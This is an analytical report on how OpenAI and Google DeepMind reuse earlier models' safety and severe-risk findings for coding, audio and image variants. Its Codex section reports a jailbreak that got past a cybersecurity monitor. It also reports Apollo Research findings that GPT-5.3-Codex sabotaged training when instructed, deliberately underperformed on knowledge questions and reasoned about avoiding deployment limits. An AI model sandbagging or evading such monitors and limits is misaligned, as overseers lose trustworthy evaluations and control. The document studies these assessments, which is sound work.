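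A coding variant may not always be better at hacking than its general-purpose counterpart. But the results are a poor basis for applying one model's verdict to the other, because even which model scores higher depends on who runs the tests and how. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while a week later GPT-5.2-Codex scored slightly above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

That week is the clearest example of what OpenAI could have missed by letting a variant inherit an earlier conclusion. It had just concluded that the GPT-5.2 models had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity, and a plausible chance is what triggers its 2025 framework. If it had extended that conclusion to GPT-5.2-Codex, it could have skipped testing what turned out to be its most capable cybersecurity model up to that point. Seven weeks later, it treated the next variant as High in cybersecurity.

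GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI based them on the safeguards for an earlier coding variant, GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Safeguards tested on older models

Some of the evidence for the new safeguards came from tests on earlier models. One of the main safeguards is a monitor that reads conversations about cybersecurity and can block dangerous requests and answers. Red teamers spent 3,526 hours testing it, starting with GPT-5.2 Thinking in December and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January.

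They found six jailbreaks that worked on all six of OpenAI's test requests, and 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI expected a newer model would probably not change the results significantly. It did not report testing this, and the results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show that a filter's catch rate can depend heavily on what the model produces.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested a model with the monitor switched on. In about ten hours, the institute developed a jailbreak that worked on 77.8 per cent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently low, because it also tracks suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them. Those measures may be enough to stop a persistent attacker, but the red teaming did not test them.

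### Biology and AI self-improvement

The first two addenda both took their biological rating from the parent model. For codex-1, OpenAI carried over the conclusion that o3 was below High. For GPT-5-Codex, it carried over GPT-5's High rating and safeguards. Carrying over a High rating is much safer, because the worst likely mistake is to protect a model more than necessary.

OpenAI ran the same four biology tests on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex got the best score so far on questions about problems in virology experiments, but both variants scored below the expert baselines on open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI treated both as High, as it had the rest of the GPT-5 series, so the new scores did not change the classification.

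On multiple-choice questions about creating biological threats, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so only 0.1 per cent of the time. OpenAI published these figures in the February card, seven weeks after GPT-5.2-Codex came out, and the December addendum does not mention them. The outer biological safeguards still applied to GPT-5.2-Codex, but it would have been wrong to assume that the model itself would refuse as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking.

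For AI self-improvement, High means roughly the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. Much of that job is programming, so here too the case for assuming that a coding variant inherits its base model's results is weak. But OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests on codex-1, and the GPT-5-Codex addendum does not discuss self-improvement.

In December, OpenAI ran four self-improvement tests on GPT-5.2-Codex. The model matched the one it was based on at reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff, and it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model on PaperBench, which asks models to replicate AI research papers. OpenAI still concluded that it did not reach High capability in self-improvement. The February card for GPT-5.3-Codex has only two self-improvement tests and omits PaperBench. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex on one and slightly lower on the other.

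Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found a bigger change: when instructed to sabotage another model's training, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. Deliberately poor answers could not have lowered the biological rating, which was already High. They would matter more for self-improvement, where OpenAI relied on low scores to rule out High, though Apollo reported the behaviour on knowledge questions, not programming tasks.

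## How do Google DeepMind's media model cards rely on earlier cards?

Google DeepMind publishes model cards with a fixed set of headings, such as training data, acceptable use and risks. It does not use addenda, and usually gives new speech or image models their own cards. But under many of the headings, these cards only refer readers to the card for the model that the new one is based on, so in practice they work much like addenda.

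Google DeepMind's cards for its recent speech and image models include many quality scores but no content safety scores. Most also include a conclusion about severe risk, always based on tests of a different model.

### Gemini 3.5 Audio, field by field

Gemini 3.5 Audio is a group of three models. Live Translate translates speech into speech in another language while the person is still talking, and Transcribe and Transcribe Live turn speech into text. The current card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), dates from 26 August and covers all three. An earlier version from June covered only Live Translate.

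Google DeepMind based all three models on Gemini 3 Pro, its general-purpose model from November 2025. Ten fields in the August card refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and most of those fields contain nothing else.

| Field | Information about the audio models | Card or page to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | None | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Training data and its processing | None | Gemini 3 Pro |
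| Hardware and software | None | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Quality tests | No scores | Separate pages on methods |
| Known limitations | Unstable voices, trouble with accents and background noise, hallucinations | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Acceptable use | None | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Safety evaluation | Types of test, no results | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Safety policies | None | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Severe risk | A comparison without scores | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash |
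| Risks and mitigations | None | Gemini 3 Pro |

Relying on the earlier card works better for the transcription models than for the translator. Google DeepMind lists audio among Gemini 3 Pro's inputs and text as its only output, so transcription uses abilities the older model already had. Live Translate also outputs speech, so Google DeepMind must have added something, but neither card explains what.

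The reference for risks is the least helpful. Google DeepMind names jailbreaks and worse behaviour in long conversations as the main risks for Gemini 3 Pro. For a live translator, a more obvious risk is mistranslating what a patient tells a doctor. The August card warns that Live Translate's voice may shift after a long pause, but lists this only as a quality limitation. OpenAI treated unintended voice changes in GPT-4o as a safety problem and built a classifier to stop them.

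The safety policies don't fit translation very well either. They aim to stop Gemini from producing harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, among other things. A chatbot can refuse to write a threat, but a translator may need to translate one for the person being threatened. Neither card explains what Live Translate should do in that case.

### How the severe-risk wording changed

The June version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), reaches the same conclusion as the August version but supports it with a different argument.

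| | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a setting for harder problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Levels the reference model did not reach | CCLs | TCLs and CCLs |
| Comparison | Live Translate is "less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro" | No "meaningful new T/CCL-relevant capabilities" and no material increase in performance |
| Conclusion | Unlikely to reach any CCL | Unlikely to reach any CCL |

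The August wording closely follows the Frontier Safety Framework's first condition for repeating a full assessment. It is more relevant than the June wording because a model can be less capable in general and still have a dangerous new ability. In principle, it also addresses the change of modality, since Google DeepMind has to consider whether live speech is a meaningful new capability.

In another way, the August claim is weaker. A model less capable than the reference model should be further from the thresholds, whereas one with no material increase in capability could be as close or slightly closer. Google DeepMind also says the reference models reached no TCLs, but for the audio models it rules out only CCLs.

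Neither version includes scores for the comparison or describes how Google DeepMind made it, so readers have to take this key step in the argument on trust. The conclusion is still very plausible, since a tool for transcribing meetings is unlikely to be better at cyberattacks than the company's most capable general models.

### Where the references lead

A reader who wants to know how often Live Translate produces harmful speech has to consult the Gemini 3 Pro card, which gives five automated content-safety results as changes relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) report similar results for two Flash models. The table shows the changes in percentage points. A decrease is an improvement in every row except tone.

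| Test | 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | 3 Flash against 2.5 Flash | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers to text | −10.4 | −3.1 | +1.17 |
| Safety in several languages | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.48 |
| Safety of text answers to images | +3.1 | −2.3 | No change |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 | +3.8 | −0.47 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 | −10.4 | +0.84 |

The chain of cards ends in measured results, but none of the five tests used audio, even though Gemini 3 Pro accepts audio input. Specialist red teams found no egregious problems with Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind does not report whether they tried spoken requests.

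The results also don't show how often any model gives a harmful answer. If the first figure is a change in the share of harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have given them in at least 10.4 per cent of cases on that test. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro could be close to zero or much higher. Readers cannot work it out by tracing the comparisons through earlier cards, because Google DeepMind keeps changing the tests and warns that results in different cards are not directly comparable.

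As with GPT-Live, comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a gradual decline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes the model as safer overall than Gemini 3 Pro, but the text and multilingual scores each worsened by about 0.1 points, which is probably noise.

The references on severe risk lead to more relevant evidence. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.7 Flash under its framework and found that it did not reach any TCL or CCL. However, the model did reach the alert threshold, an early warning mark below the CCL, for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the latter area, it gave experts modest uplift over what they could find on the web, and some experts got accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google DeepMind judged the model to be below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts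 had to steer it to get certain details.

The audio card mentions neither alert threshold. These results probably matter little for a transcription model, but they show that the reference model was not far below at least one threshold. The 3.7 Flash card describes the results only in words and refers readers to a separate report for more.

Some chains of references are longer. Readers have to consult the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash to find the acceptable uses of 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the card for 3.5 Flash, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers them to the card for 3 Flash. A developer therefore has to open at least four documents to find out what 3.7 Flash should not be used for.

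### Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and the 2.5 audio models

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google DeepMind's counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-Live-1. It holds spoken conversations and can also take in video. Despite its name, it is based on Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (March 2026) includes results from three capability tests. The model scored 95.9 per cent on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about recordings, with its thinking setting on high, but only 70.5 per cent with minimal thinking. Safety could also differ between the two settings, as it did between the two modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0. The card lists the safety policies in full but has no content-safety scores for either setting.

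Google DeepMind clearly could have given readers at least one safety result for Flash Live. It converted written prompts to speech for one of the ability tests, which measures how well a model books travel through a series of software functions. OpenAI had used the same method in 2024 to test GPT-4o's refusals in speech.

For severe risk, Google DeepMind made the same argument as in the June card for Live Translate, that the model is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This argument is least convincing for manipulation, because a voice assistant that is worse at mathematics than Gemini 3.1 Pro might still be more persuasive if people respond to its voice. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt that a voice has a large effect, but GPT-4o is a much older model, and Google DeepMind reports no test of its own on Flash Live.

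There is even less information on the earlier Gemini 2.5 native-audio models, which also produced speech directly. Google's index of model cards has no separate entry for them. The Flash Live card includes some of their ability scores as a baseline, such as the December 2025 version's 90.7 per cent on Big Bench Audio.

Google DeepMind has since grouped its audio models more consistently. In April 2026, it updated the Flash Live card to include a text-to-speech model, and the index lists one card from September for four Gemini 3.8 audio models.

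### The image models

Google DeepMind's image models, better known as Nano Banana, also have separate cards. These cards have far more original content than the audio cards, nearly all of it about quality.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) compares the model with four others in 16 areas, such as editing charts and rendering text. People compared pictures from different models side by side, and Google DeepMind turned their preferences into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Google DeepMind also checked that the new model performed no worse than the previous one on that model's popular uses. The card describes human red teaming and independent checks by staff outside the development team, but gives no results from either.

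The parent models' scores do not fill this gap. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is based on Gemini 3 Flash, whose safety score for images improved by 2.3 points, but that test measures whether the model writes something harmful when a user shows it a picture. An image generator can also produce a harmful picture from a harmless-looking prompt. No test in the parent's card could detect that, because the parent cannot generate images.

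OpenAI's image cards are much more informative on this point because they report how often difficult prompts led to an unsafe picture. The cards discussed here don't include enough information to estimate a comparable rate for any of the Nano Banana models.

The severe-risk arguments vary between image cards. The Gemini 3 Pro Image card reports only that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any CCL, and leaves readers to assume that this also applies to the image model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind wrote that the model was "likely to perform similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro". By June, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) had returned to the argument that the new model is less capable.

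| Media model | Date of card | Based on | Content-safety scores | Argument on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None | Result for Gemini 3 Pro, no comparison |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | None | Similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | None | Less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro |
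| Gemini Omni Flash | May 2026 | No model named | None | No section |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | None | Less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | Less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio | August 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | None | No meaningful new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash |

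The claim of similarity is the strangest of these. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image comes from a smaller model family than Gemini 3.1 Pro and is mainly for making pictures, so it is unclear what the two would do similarly. The word "likely" also suggests that the claim is a prediction rather than a measurement.

Google DeepMind's older media models, Imagen for pictures and Veo for video, are not part of the Gemini family. Google last updated the Imagen 4 card on 20 May 2025 and the Veo 3 card on 13 January 2026. Google DeepMind introduced TCLs after both dates, so neither card can contain a verdict on them. Veo 3.1 Lite has had its own card since April 2026, but the full Veo 3.1 has no separate entry.

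### Gemini Omni Flash

Gemini Omni Flash makes and edits videos with sound, and accepts text, pictures, audio and video as input. Google launched it on 19 May 2026 in the Gemini app, its film-making tool Flow, and YouTube.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) relies on other cards less than the audio cards do. It does not name a parent model, and it briefly describes the training data and safeguards itself. Google DeepMind used filters and its SynthID watermark, and red teamed the model with both people and programs. The company also reported that the model could change what people say in a video, and that it was restricting this feature until it better understood how to offer it safely.

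The launch card has no safety scores and no section on severe risk. Instead, Google DeepMind describes its approach as similar to the one for its other Gemini models and links to the severe-risk report on Gemini 3 Pro. The company does not say whether it assessed Omni Flash under the Frontier Safety Framework or decided that the framework did not apply.

OpenAI had argued that Sora posed little severe risk because it only made videos, but that argument is somewhat weaker for Omni Flash. Google DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says Omni Flash has much more knowledge of the world than Veo because of Gemini's training data, according to Agentpedia, a website for developers, which cites The Verge. In one demonstration, Google used Omni Flash to make an animated explanation of how proteins fold. A model that can make such a video could in principle make one that explains something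 more dangerous, although clips lasted at most ten seconds at launch, which leaves little room for detailed instructions.

The developer version makes the missing section more important. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* describes a model that produces text as well as video, while the launch card lists only video with audio. If the model can answer in text, Google DeepMind could run many of its existing text-model tests on it.

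Google DeepMind also postponed publishing the results of its quality tests. It promised to share evaluations of five abilities when it released the model to developers and business customers: text-to-video, image-to-video, reference-to-video, video editing and image generation. Agentpedia dates the developer preview to 30 June, so the condition for publishing the evaluations was met six weeks after launch.

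It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has kept this promise. Google updated the card on 27 August, the day it announced Omni 1.1 Flash. Agentpedia's guide, which covers events up to 31 August, reports that the updated card also describes the new version but still lists "No public benchmarks" among the model's limitations. This is weak evidence that the scores had not appeared by then, because the guide relies heavily on launch material. On its product page, *Creating your prompts*, Google DeepMind claims "exceptional results" in four of the five abilities.

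Even if the scores have appeared, they would measure video quality, not how often the filters fail. This limitation matters more for Omni 1.1 Flash, which can continue an existing video, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. The feature is useful to film-makers, but it might also let someone add invented events to the end of real footage. A third version, Omni 1.2 Flash, has had its own entry in the index since at least 5 November.

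### Is this a good format?

The format has advantages over OpenAI's mixture of cards, addenda and launch posts. The headings are nearly always the same, so readers know where to look, and they can usually find which model the new one is based on in the field for model dependencies. The index makes it easy to find the card for a particular model and check when Google last updated it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Images 1.5 with no safety document, and such an omission would be harder to overlook in Google's system.

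References also avoid needless copying, which can introduce mistakes. In the Flash Live card, for example, Google DeepMind concludes that "Gemini 3.1 Flash" is unlikely to reach any CCL, leaving out the word "Live". In the 3.7 Flash card, a table compares the model with 3.6 Flash, but the note below it describes a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash. Both look like errors from reusing standard text. For information that is the same, such as the hardware used to train the parent model, a reference is better than another copy.

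The main drawback is that a card can look complete when it has almost no safety information about its model. An addendum's title at least shows that the document is only part of the evidence. The audio card has a heading for every important subject, but a reader has to open several other documents to find out that none of them has a safety score for speech.

Cards can also change after publication. In June, Google DeepMind warned in the card that Live Translate's voice might change gender during a session, and explained how it measured translation quality, delay and naturalness. The August version omits both and does not list what changed. Google DeepMind may have fixed the voice problem or just shortened the text. The cards to which the audio card refers can change in the same way, so a claim it inherits could change without any edit to the audio card itself.

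Google DeepMind could fix much of this while keeping the format. It could add a row for spoken or generated output to the table of safety results it already publishes for text models, give the actual rates alongside the changes, and publish the scores behind its statement that a new model has no meaningful new capabilities. It could also date each reference so that readers know which version of the older card it cites.

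## Did GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk verdict hold for images?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, it addressed severe risk in a single footnote, writing that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations beyond those originally conducted for GPT-4o". The ratings from August 2024 therefore still applied: Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and Medium for persuasion. Those ratings came from tests of GPT-4o's text and speech that did not cover image generation.

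OpenAI presumably thought that adding image generation had not changed GPT-4o's knowledge. That is a sensible starting point for assessing biological risk, because a model can't draw a procedure without knowledge of it. It is a poor basis for assessing persuasion risk, which doesn't depend only on knowledge. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion three weeks later and did not revisit it in later image cards.

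OpenAI gave readers a reason to doubt the footnote even for weapons. It warned in the same addendum that, without safeguards, the generator could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons", and it also promoted the generator as able to draw on everything GPT-4o knew.

The closest thing to a test of this risk was the content-safety test on illicit instructions, which used 25 examples from human red teamers and 309 synthetic ones. It covered weapons, violent wrongdoing and other crimes such as theft, without separate scores for each. It measured how often the system let forbidden pictures through and how often it refused permitted requests. A bomb diagram that would never work counted the same as an accurate one, so the test could not show whether GPT-4o's pictures would help anyone commit these crimes.

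OpenAI took a different approach in each of its next two image cards.

| | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Earlier rating of GPT-4o | Expert review of pictures | Text-model tests with drawn answers |
| Cybersecurity | Earlier rating of GPT-4o | Argument without a test | Text-model tests with drawn answers |
| AI self-improvement | Earlier rating of GPT-4o's autonomy | Argument without a test | Argument without a test |
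| Biological safeguards | General rules on weapons and illicit instructions | Those for a High model, with a policy for images | Same approach as for Images 2.0 |

### An expert examines the pictures

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce infographics and other pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances, such as biotoxins (poisons made by living things). It then asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. The expert found that "in limited cases" the pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it uses for models with High capability in biology.

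This does not mean that Images 2.0 reached High. OpenAI describes the threshold in its GPT-5 card as meaningfully helping a novice create severe biological harm. An accurate infographic about one step in making a toxin could fall well short of that. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model in 2025, when it also lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

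The main advantage of an expert review is that the expert sees what a user would see. A drawing can clarify a difficult step by showing how pieces of equipment fit together, which a multiple-choice test of the model's knowledge would miss. The review can also reveal a problem with very few examples, because one accurate and dangerous picture proves that the model can produce one.

It is much harder to rule out a danger with such a review, because if the expert had found nothing, OpenAI might just have tried the wrong prompts. Accurate pictures also don't prove uplift, since the same information might be easy to find in a textbook or on the web. To measure uplift properly, OpenAI would need to compare novices who had the pictures with novices who had only other sources. It could do this safely by giving them a harmless task that requires similar skills.

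OpenAI also does not say whether the expert's pictures were made in thinking mode, in which Images 2.0 can search the web before it draws. If they were, another part of the system may have found the accurate information that the image model drew. The pictures would be just as dangerous, but testing the image model by itself would underestimate the risk.

### A biological policy for images

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote an image version of its existing biological safety policy for text and added it to the rules that its safety monitor enforces. The monitor checks uploads as well as finished images, so a user cannot avoid the check by uploading a half-finished diagram for the model to complete, if the monitor recognises what the diagram shows.

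OpenAI also uses the monitor's findings in its system for looking for biological misuse across conversations. Reasoning models and human reviewers examine suspicious activity, and OpenAI suspends some accounts if it finds a pattern of misuse. This could help against someone who asks for one harmless-looking part of a procedure at a time.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images and found its recall and precision comparable to those of OpenAI's text systems. Recall is the share of forbidden images that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are forbidden. OpenAI does not give either figure for images or text.

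The description of the test set is also puzzling, because OpenAI writes that all 772 images "fell into this risk category". If every image was forbidden, every flag was correct, and the monitor would have had perfect precision even if it would wrongly flag ordinary biology diagrams. OpenAI probably included some harmless images, or used "risk category" to mean biology in general. Without the numbers of harmful and harmless images, readers can learn little from the claim about precision.

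False alarms matter because the monitor checks so many pictures. By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Suppose that one in a million broke the biological policy, and that the monitor caught 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. These rates are invented, but they show the scale of the problem:

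- Forbidden images each week: 4,000
- Forbidden images missed: 200
- Harmless images blocked: about 4 million

More than 99.9 per cent of the blocked images would be harmless, even though the monitor would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless images. Many of the wrongly blocked images would probably come from students and teachers, whose diagrams of cells and laboratory methods are most likely to resemble forbidden material.

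The new policy also shows why ratings and safeguards need separate treatment. By April 2026, OpenAI had been treating its main text models as High in biology for months. It could have reached the same precautionary decision without consulting an expert by giving Images 2.0 the same rating. But it would still have needed a new safeguard, because the dangerous content may first appear in the image.

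### Answers drawn as pictures

For Images 2.5, OpenAI looked for a way to reuse its tests of text models. An image model normally answers with a picture, so OpenAI changed how the model gave its answer:

1. It took a task from an existing biology or cybersecurity test.
2. It told the model to draw a picture containing a scratchpad, where it worked through the problem, and a final answer.
3. It graded only the final answer, using the same criteria as for a text model.

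The scratchpad lets the model write out intermediate steps, which usually helps language models on hard problems. Without it, an image model that had to draw the answer immediately might look less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI did not grade the scratchpad, so a correct answer counted even if the working was messy.

OpenAI concluded that neither Sunburst nor Flare, the two Images 2.5 models, crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. It kept the High-level biological safeguards anyway. It published no scores and did not name the tests, so readers cannot tell how close the models came to either threshold.

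The method has a clear advantage over the expert review because OpenAI can repeat it with the same questions and grading rules for each new image model. It also tests whether the model can convey an answer in an image, which a text model's score could not show.

A low score is harder to interpret, because drawing errors can spoil correct answers, especially long ones. If a model draws each character correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, they spoil only 1 per cent of correct single-letter answers, as in a multiple-choice test. For an answer that must match an exact string of 40 characters, the chance of drawing every character correctly is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. If 60 per cent of the model's answers to such questions were correct before drawing errors, it would score only about 40 per cent.

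If the model relies on a number it drew wrongly in the scratchpad, it may reach the wrong answer even though it knows the method. A picture also has limited room for long answers, such as a full laboratory procedure or a working exploit.

These problems are probably smaller for Images 2.5 than they would have been for GPT-4o. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports that OpenAI called the previous version a "step change", partly for how well it could draw dense text. OpenAI could measure the effect directly by asking the model to copy a set of correct answers into pictures. If the grader could read nearly all of them, bad drawing would be unlikely to explain low scores on the real tests.

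Refusals could also hide what the models know. OpenAI does not say whether it turned off the biological policy and the models' other safeguards for these tests. If it left them on, the models may have produced no picture for some questions, and a grader would probably have counted those as failures. Text models refuse test questions as well. In one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave limited answers to 30 per cent of the questions.

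Even if the lettering were perfect and the model never refused, grading its drawn answers would not measure what worried the expert in April, because the grader checks for a correct final answer and gives no credit for a clear diagram. A model could score badly on written virology questions and still draw an infographic that makes a known procedure easier to follow.

The results for the two versions are therefore compatible. Images 2.5 could fall below High on the adapted tests and still produce pictures like those the expert flagged in Images 2.0. OpenAI was right to keep the safeguards, because it says Images 2.5 makes more accurate infographics and it reports no new expert review.

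### From an argument to a test in cybersecurity

In April, OpenAI dismissed both cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks by arguing that image models cannot create and execute code in a way that would let people scale up attacks or automate AI research. In September, it used this argument only for self-improvement and ran the drawn-answer tests for cybersecurity, without explaining the change.

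The April argument's conclusion was mostly right. OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity concerns models that automate large parts of an attack, and a model that can only return pictures is badly suited to that. But even though an image model cannot run code itself, it can produce a picture containing code that another program can read and run. It might also give useful advice, for instance by marking the weak points on an uploaded diagram of a company's network.

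Testing was an improvement, but the choice of tasks matters a lot. In OpenAI's usual cybersecurity tests, a model often has to run a command, look at the result and decide what to do next. An image model cannot do this in one picture. OpenAI could have had a program copy commands from each picture, run them and send back the results, but it describes only a single picture with a final answer. If it tested only questions that fit this format, the result shows that the models lack some of the knowledge needed for hacking, but it is weaker evidence about what someone could do by connecting an image model to other tools.

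OpenAI added no special cybersecurity safeguards for Images 2.5. This is reasonable if the scores were far below the threshold, but would be harder to defend if they were just below it and the drawing method failed to measure some of the models' knowledge.

### What changed with Images 2.6

The main new risk in Images 2.6 comes from animated GIFs, in which harmless frames can together form a forbidden scene. According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges this risk in the card. The company added safeguards for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but said that violations involving movement remained hard to detect.

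OpenAI also tested still images with 3,077 difficult prompts. Violating pictures got past the safeguards at a rate of 1.72 per cent for Sunburst and 2.14 per cent for Flare. The overall differences from Images 2.5 were not statistically significant. Arab48 does not mention biology or cybersecurity, so it is unclear from its account whether OpenAI repeated the drawn-answer tests.

There are good reasons to repeat at least the expert review. A GIF can show a laboratory technique as a sequence of movements, which may be easier for a novice to copy than a still diagram. A monitor that checks each frame separately might also miss a procedure shown across several frames. OpenAI's admission about movement probably refers mainly to sexual or violent content, but the same weakness could affect the biological policy.

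ETV Bharat reports that Images 2.6 can also export SVG files. An SVG file stores a picture as text that describes its shapes, and it can contain scripts that run in a web browser. OpenAI's filters may well remove these scripts, and drawing a logo as an SVG is very different from hacking. But SVG export means the claim that image models cannot create code is less clear-cut than it was in April.

### Was the 2025 verdict wrong?

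The problem the expert found with a few pictures from Images 2.0 probably doesn't show that GPT-4o could have produced the same ones. Images 2.0 is a much stronger system, released almost 13 months after GPT-4o's image generator. According to Engadget, OpenAI said it was especially better at following detailed instructions, drawing dense text and placing objects in relation to each other, all of which a useful technical diagram needs. GPT-4o's biological risk had also started at Low, while OpenAI's newer text models were at High.

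But OpenAI had little direct evidence for its decision in 2025. It had identified weapon schematics as a new risk, and it could have asked an expert to look at a few dozen of them before launch, which would have taken much less work than repeating every severe-risk test on GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish an expert assessment of dangerous pictures from ChatGPT until April 2026.

The April finding undermines the general assumption that text results are enough to judge the risk from a model's images. Text tests can estimate a model's knowledge well, but they cannot measure how useful its drawings are or whether a monitor will detect a dangerous one. OpenAI in effect accepted that its existing protection for text was not enough when it wrote a separate biological policy for images.

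OpenAI could still test how well the 2025 verdict held if it has kept the original generator. It would need to run the April 2026 prompts on GPT-4o and show the expert both models' pictures without saying which model made them. If GPT-4o's pictures were useless to a novice, the footnote would have been correct, even though OpenAI had not tested it at the time.

### Missing figures

OpenAI could publish most of the missing information without revealing anything dangerous, since it consists of counts, percentages and short descriptions of methods.

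| Missing information | What it would help readers judge |
|---|---|
| Number of pictures the expert examined, and number judged risky | Whether "limited cases" means 1 per cent or 20 |
| Mode and safeguards used to make those pictures | Whether the risk came from the image model, web search or both, and whether ordinary users could have produced the pictures |
| A second expert's independent ratings | How much the finding depends on one person's judgement |
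| Recall, precision and the mix of images in the monitor tests | How many dangerous pictures the monitor misses, and how many harmless ones it blocks |
| Names of the adapted tests and scores on each | How far Images 2.5 was below High |
| Refusal rate in those tests | Whether low scores reflect ignorance or caution |
| Scores for a related text model on the same questions | How much knowledge is lost when a model has to draw its answer |

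The text baseline is perhaps the most useful of these. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 text models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Two months later, it found that both Images 2.5 models were below High in the same fields. The image models may know much less, or they may know almost as much but lose points when they draw their answers. The published results are not enough to tell which.

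## Does safety training in text carry over to images and speech?

Developers also carry over claims about what a model refuses. OpenAI's comparisons of text with images and speech were mostly reassuring, and independent researchers have since made similar comparisons on many more models. Several recent models refuse a spoken request about as often as a typed one when the harm is in the words. Models refuse less reliably when the harm is in a picture or in the way someone speaks.

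### Requests with pictures

For *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 prompts whose unsafe meaning is clear only from the text and picture together, such as a question about drinking "all of this" with a photo of bleach. They also wrote a text-only version of each prompt, gave both sets to two models and labelled the answers by hand.

MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3 per cent of prompts with pictures and 2.5 per cent of text prompts. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1 per cent of each set, so its refusals seem to have carried over well to pictures, at least for simple requests like these.

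But GPT-4o understood the pictures less well than the text. Röttger and colleagues call an answer "safe by accident" if it is harmless but doesn't recognise the danger, often because the model has misread the photo. Such answers made up 5.5 per cent of GPT-4o's responses to pictures and 0.5 per cent of its responses to text. For the seven open models they tested with pictures, the average was 28.5 per cent. A successor that is better at recognising images might understand more of these requests and comply with some of them, so we can't safely assume that the older model's score applies to it.

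*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer open models on 472 harmful requests, each in three versions. The first version made the request directly in text. The other two put the harm only in a picture, which either showed the harmful subject or contained harmful text. Both used the same neutral text instruction to list the steps of the activity shown.

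| Refusals (per cent) | Typed request | Picture of the subject | Harmful text in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking version | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
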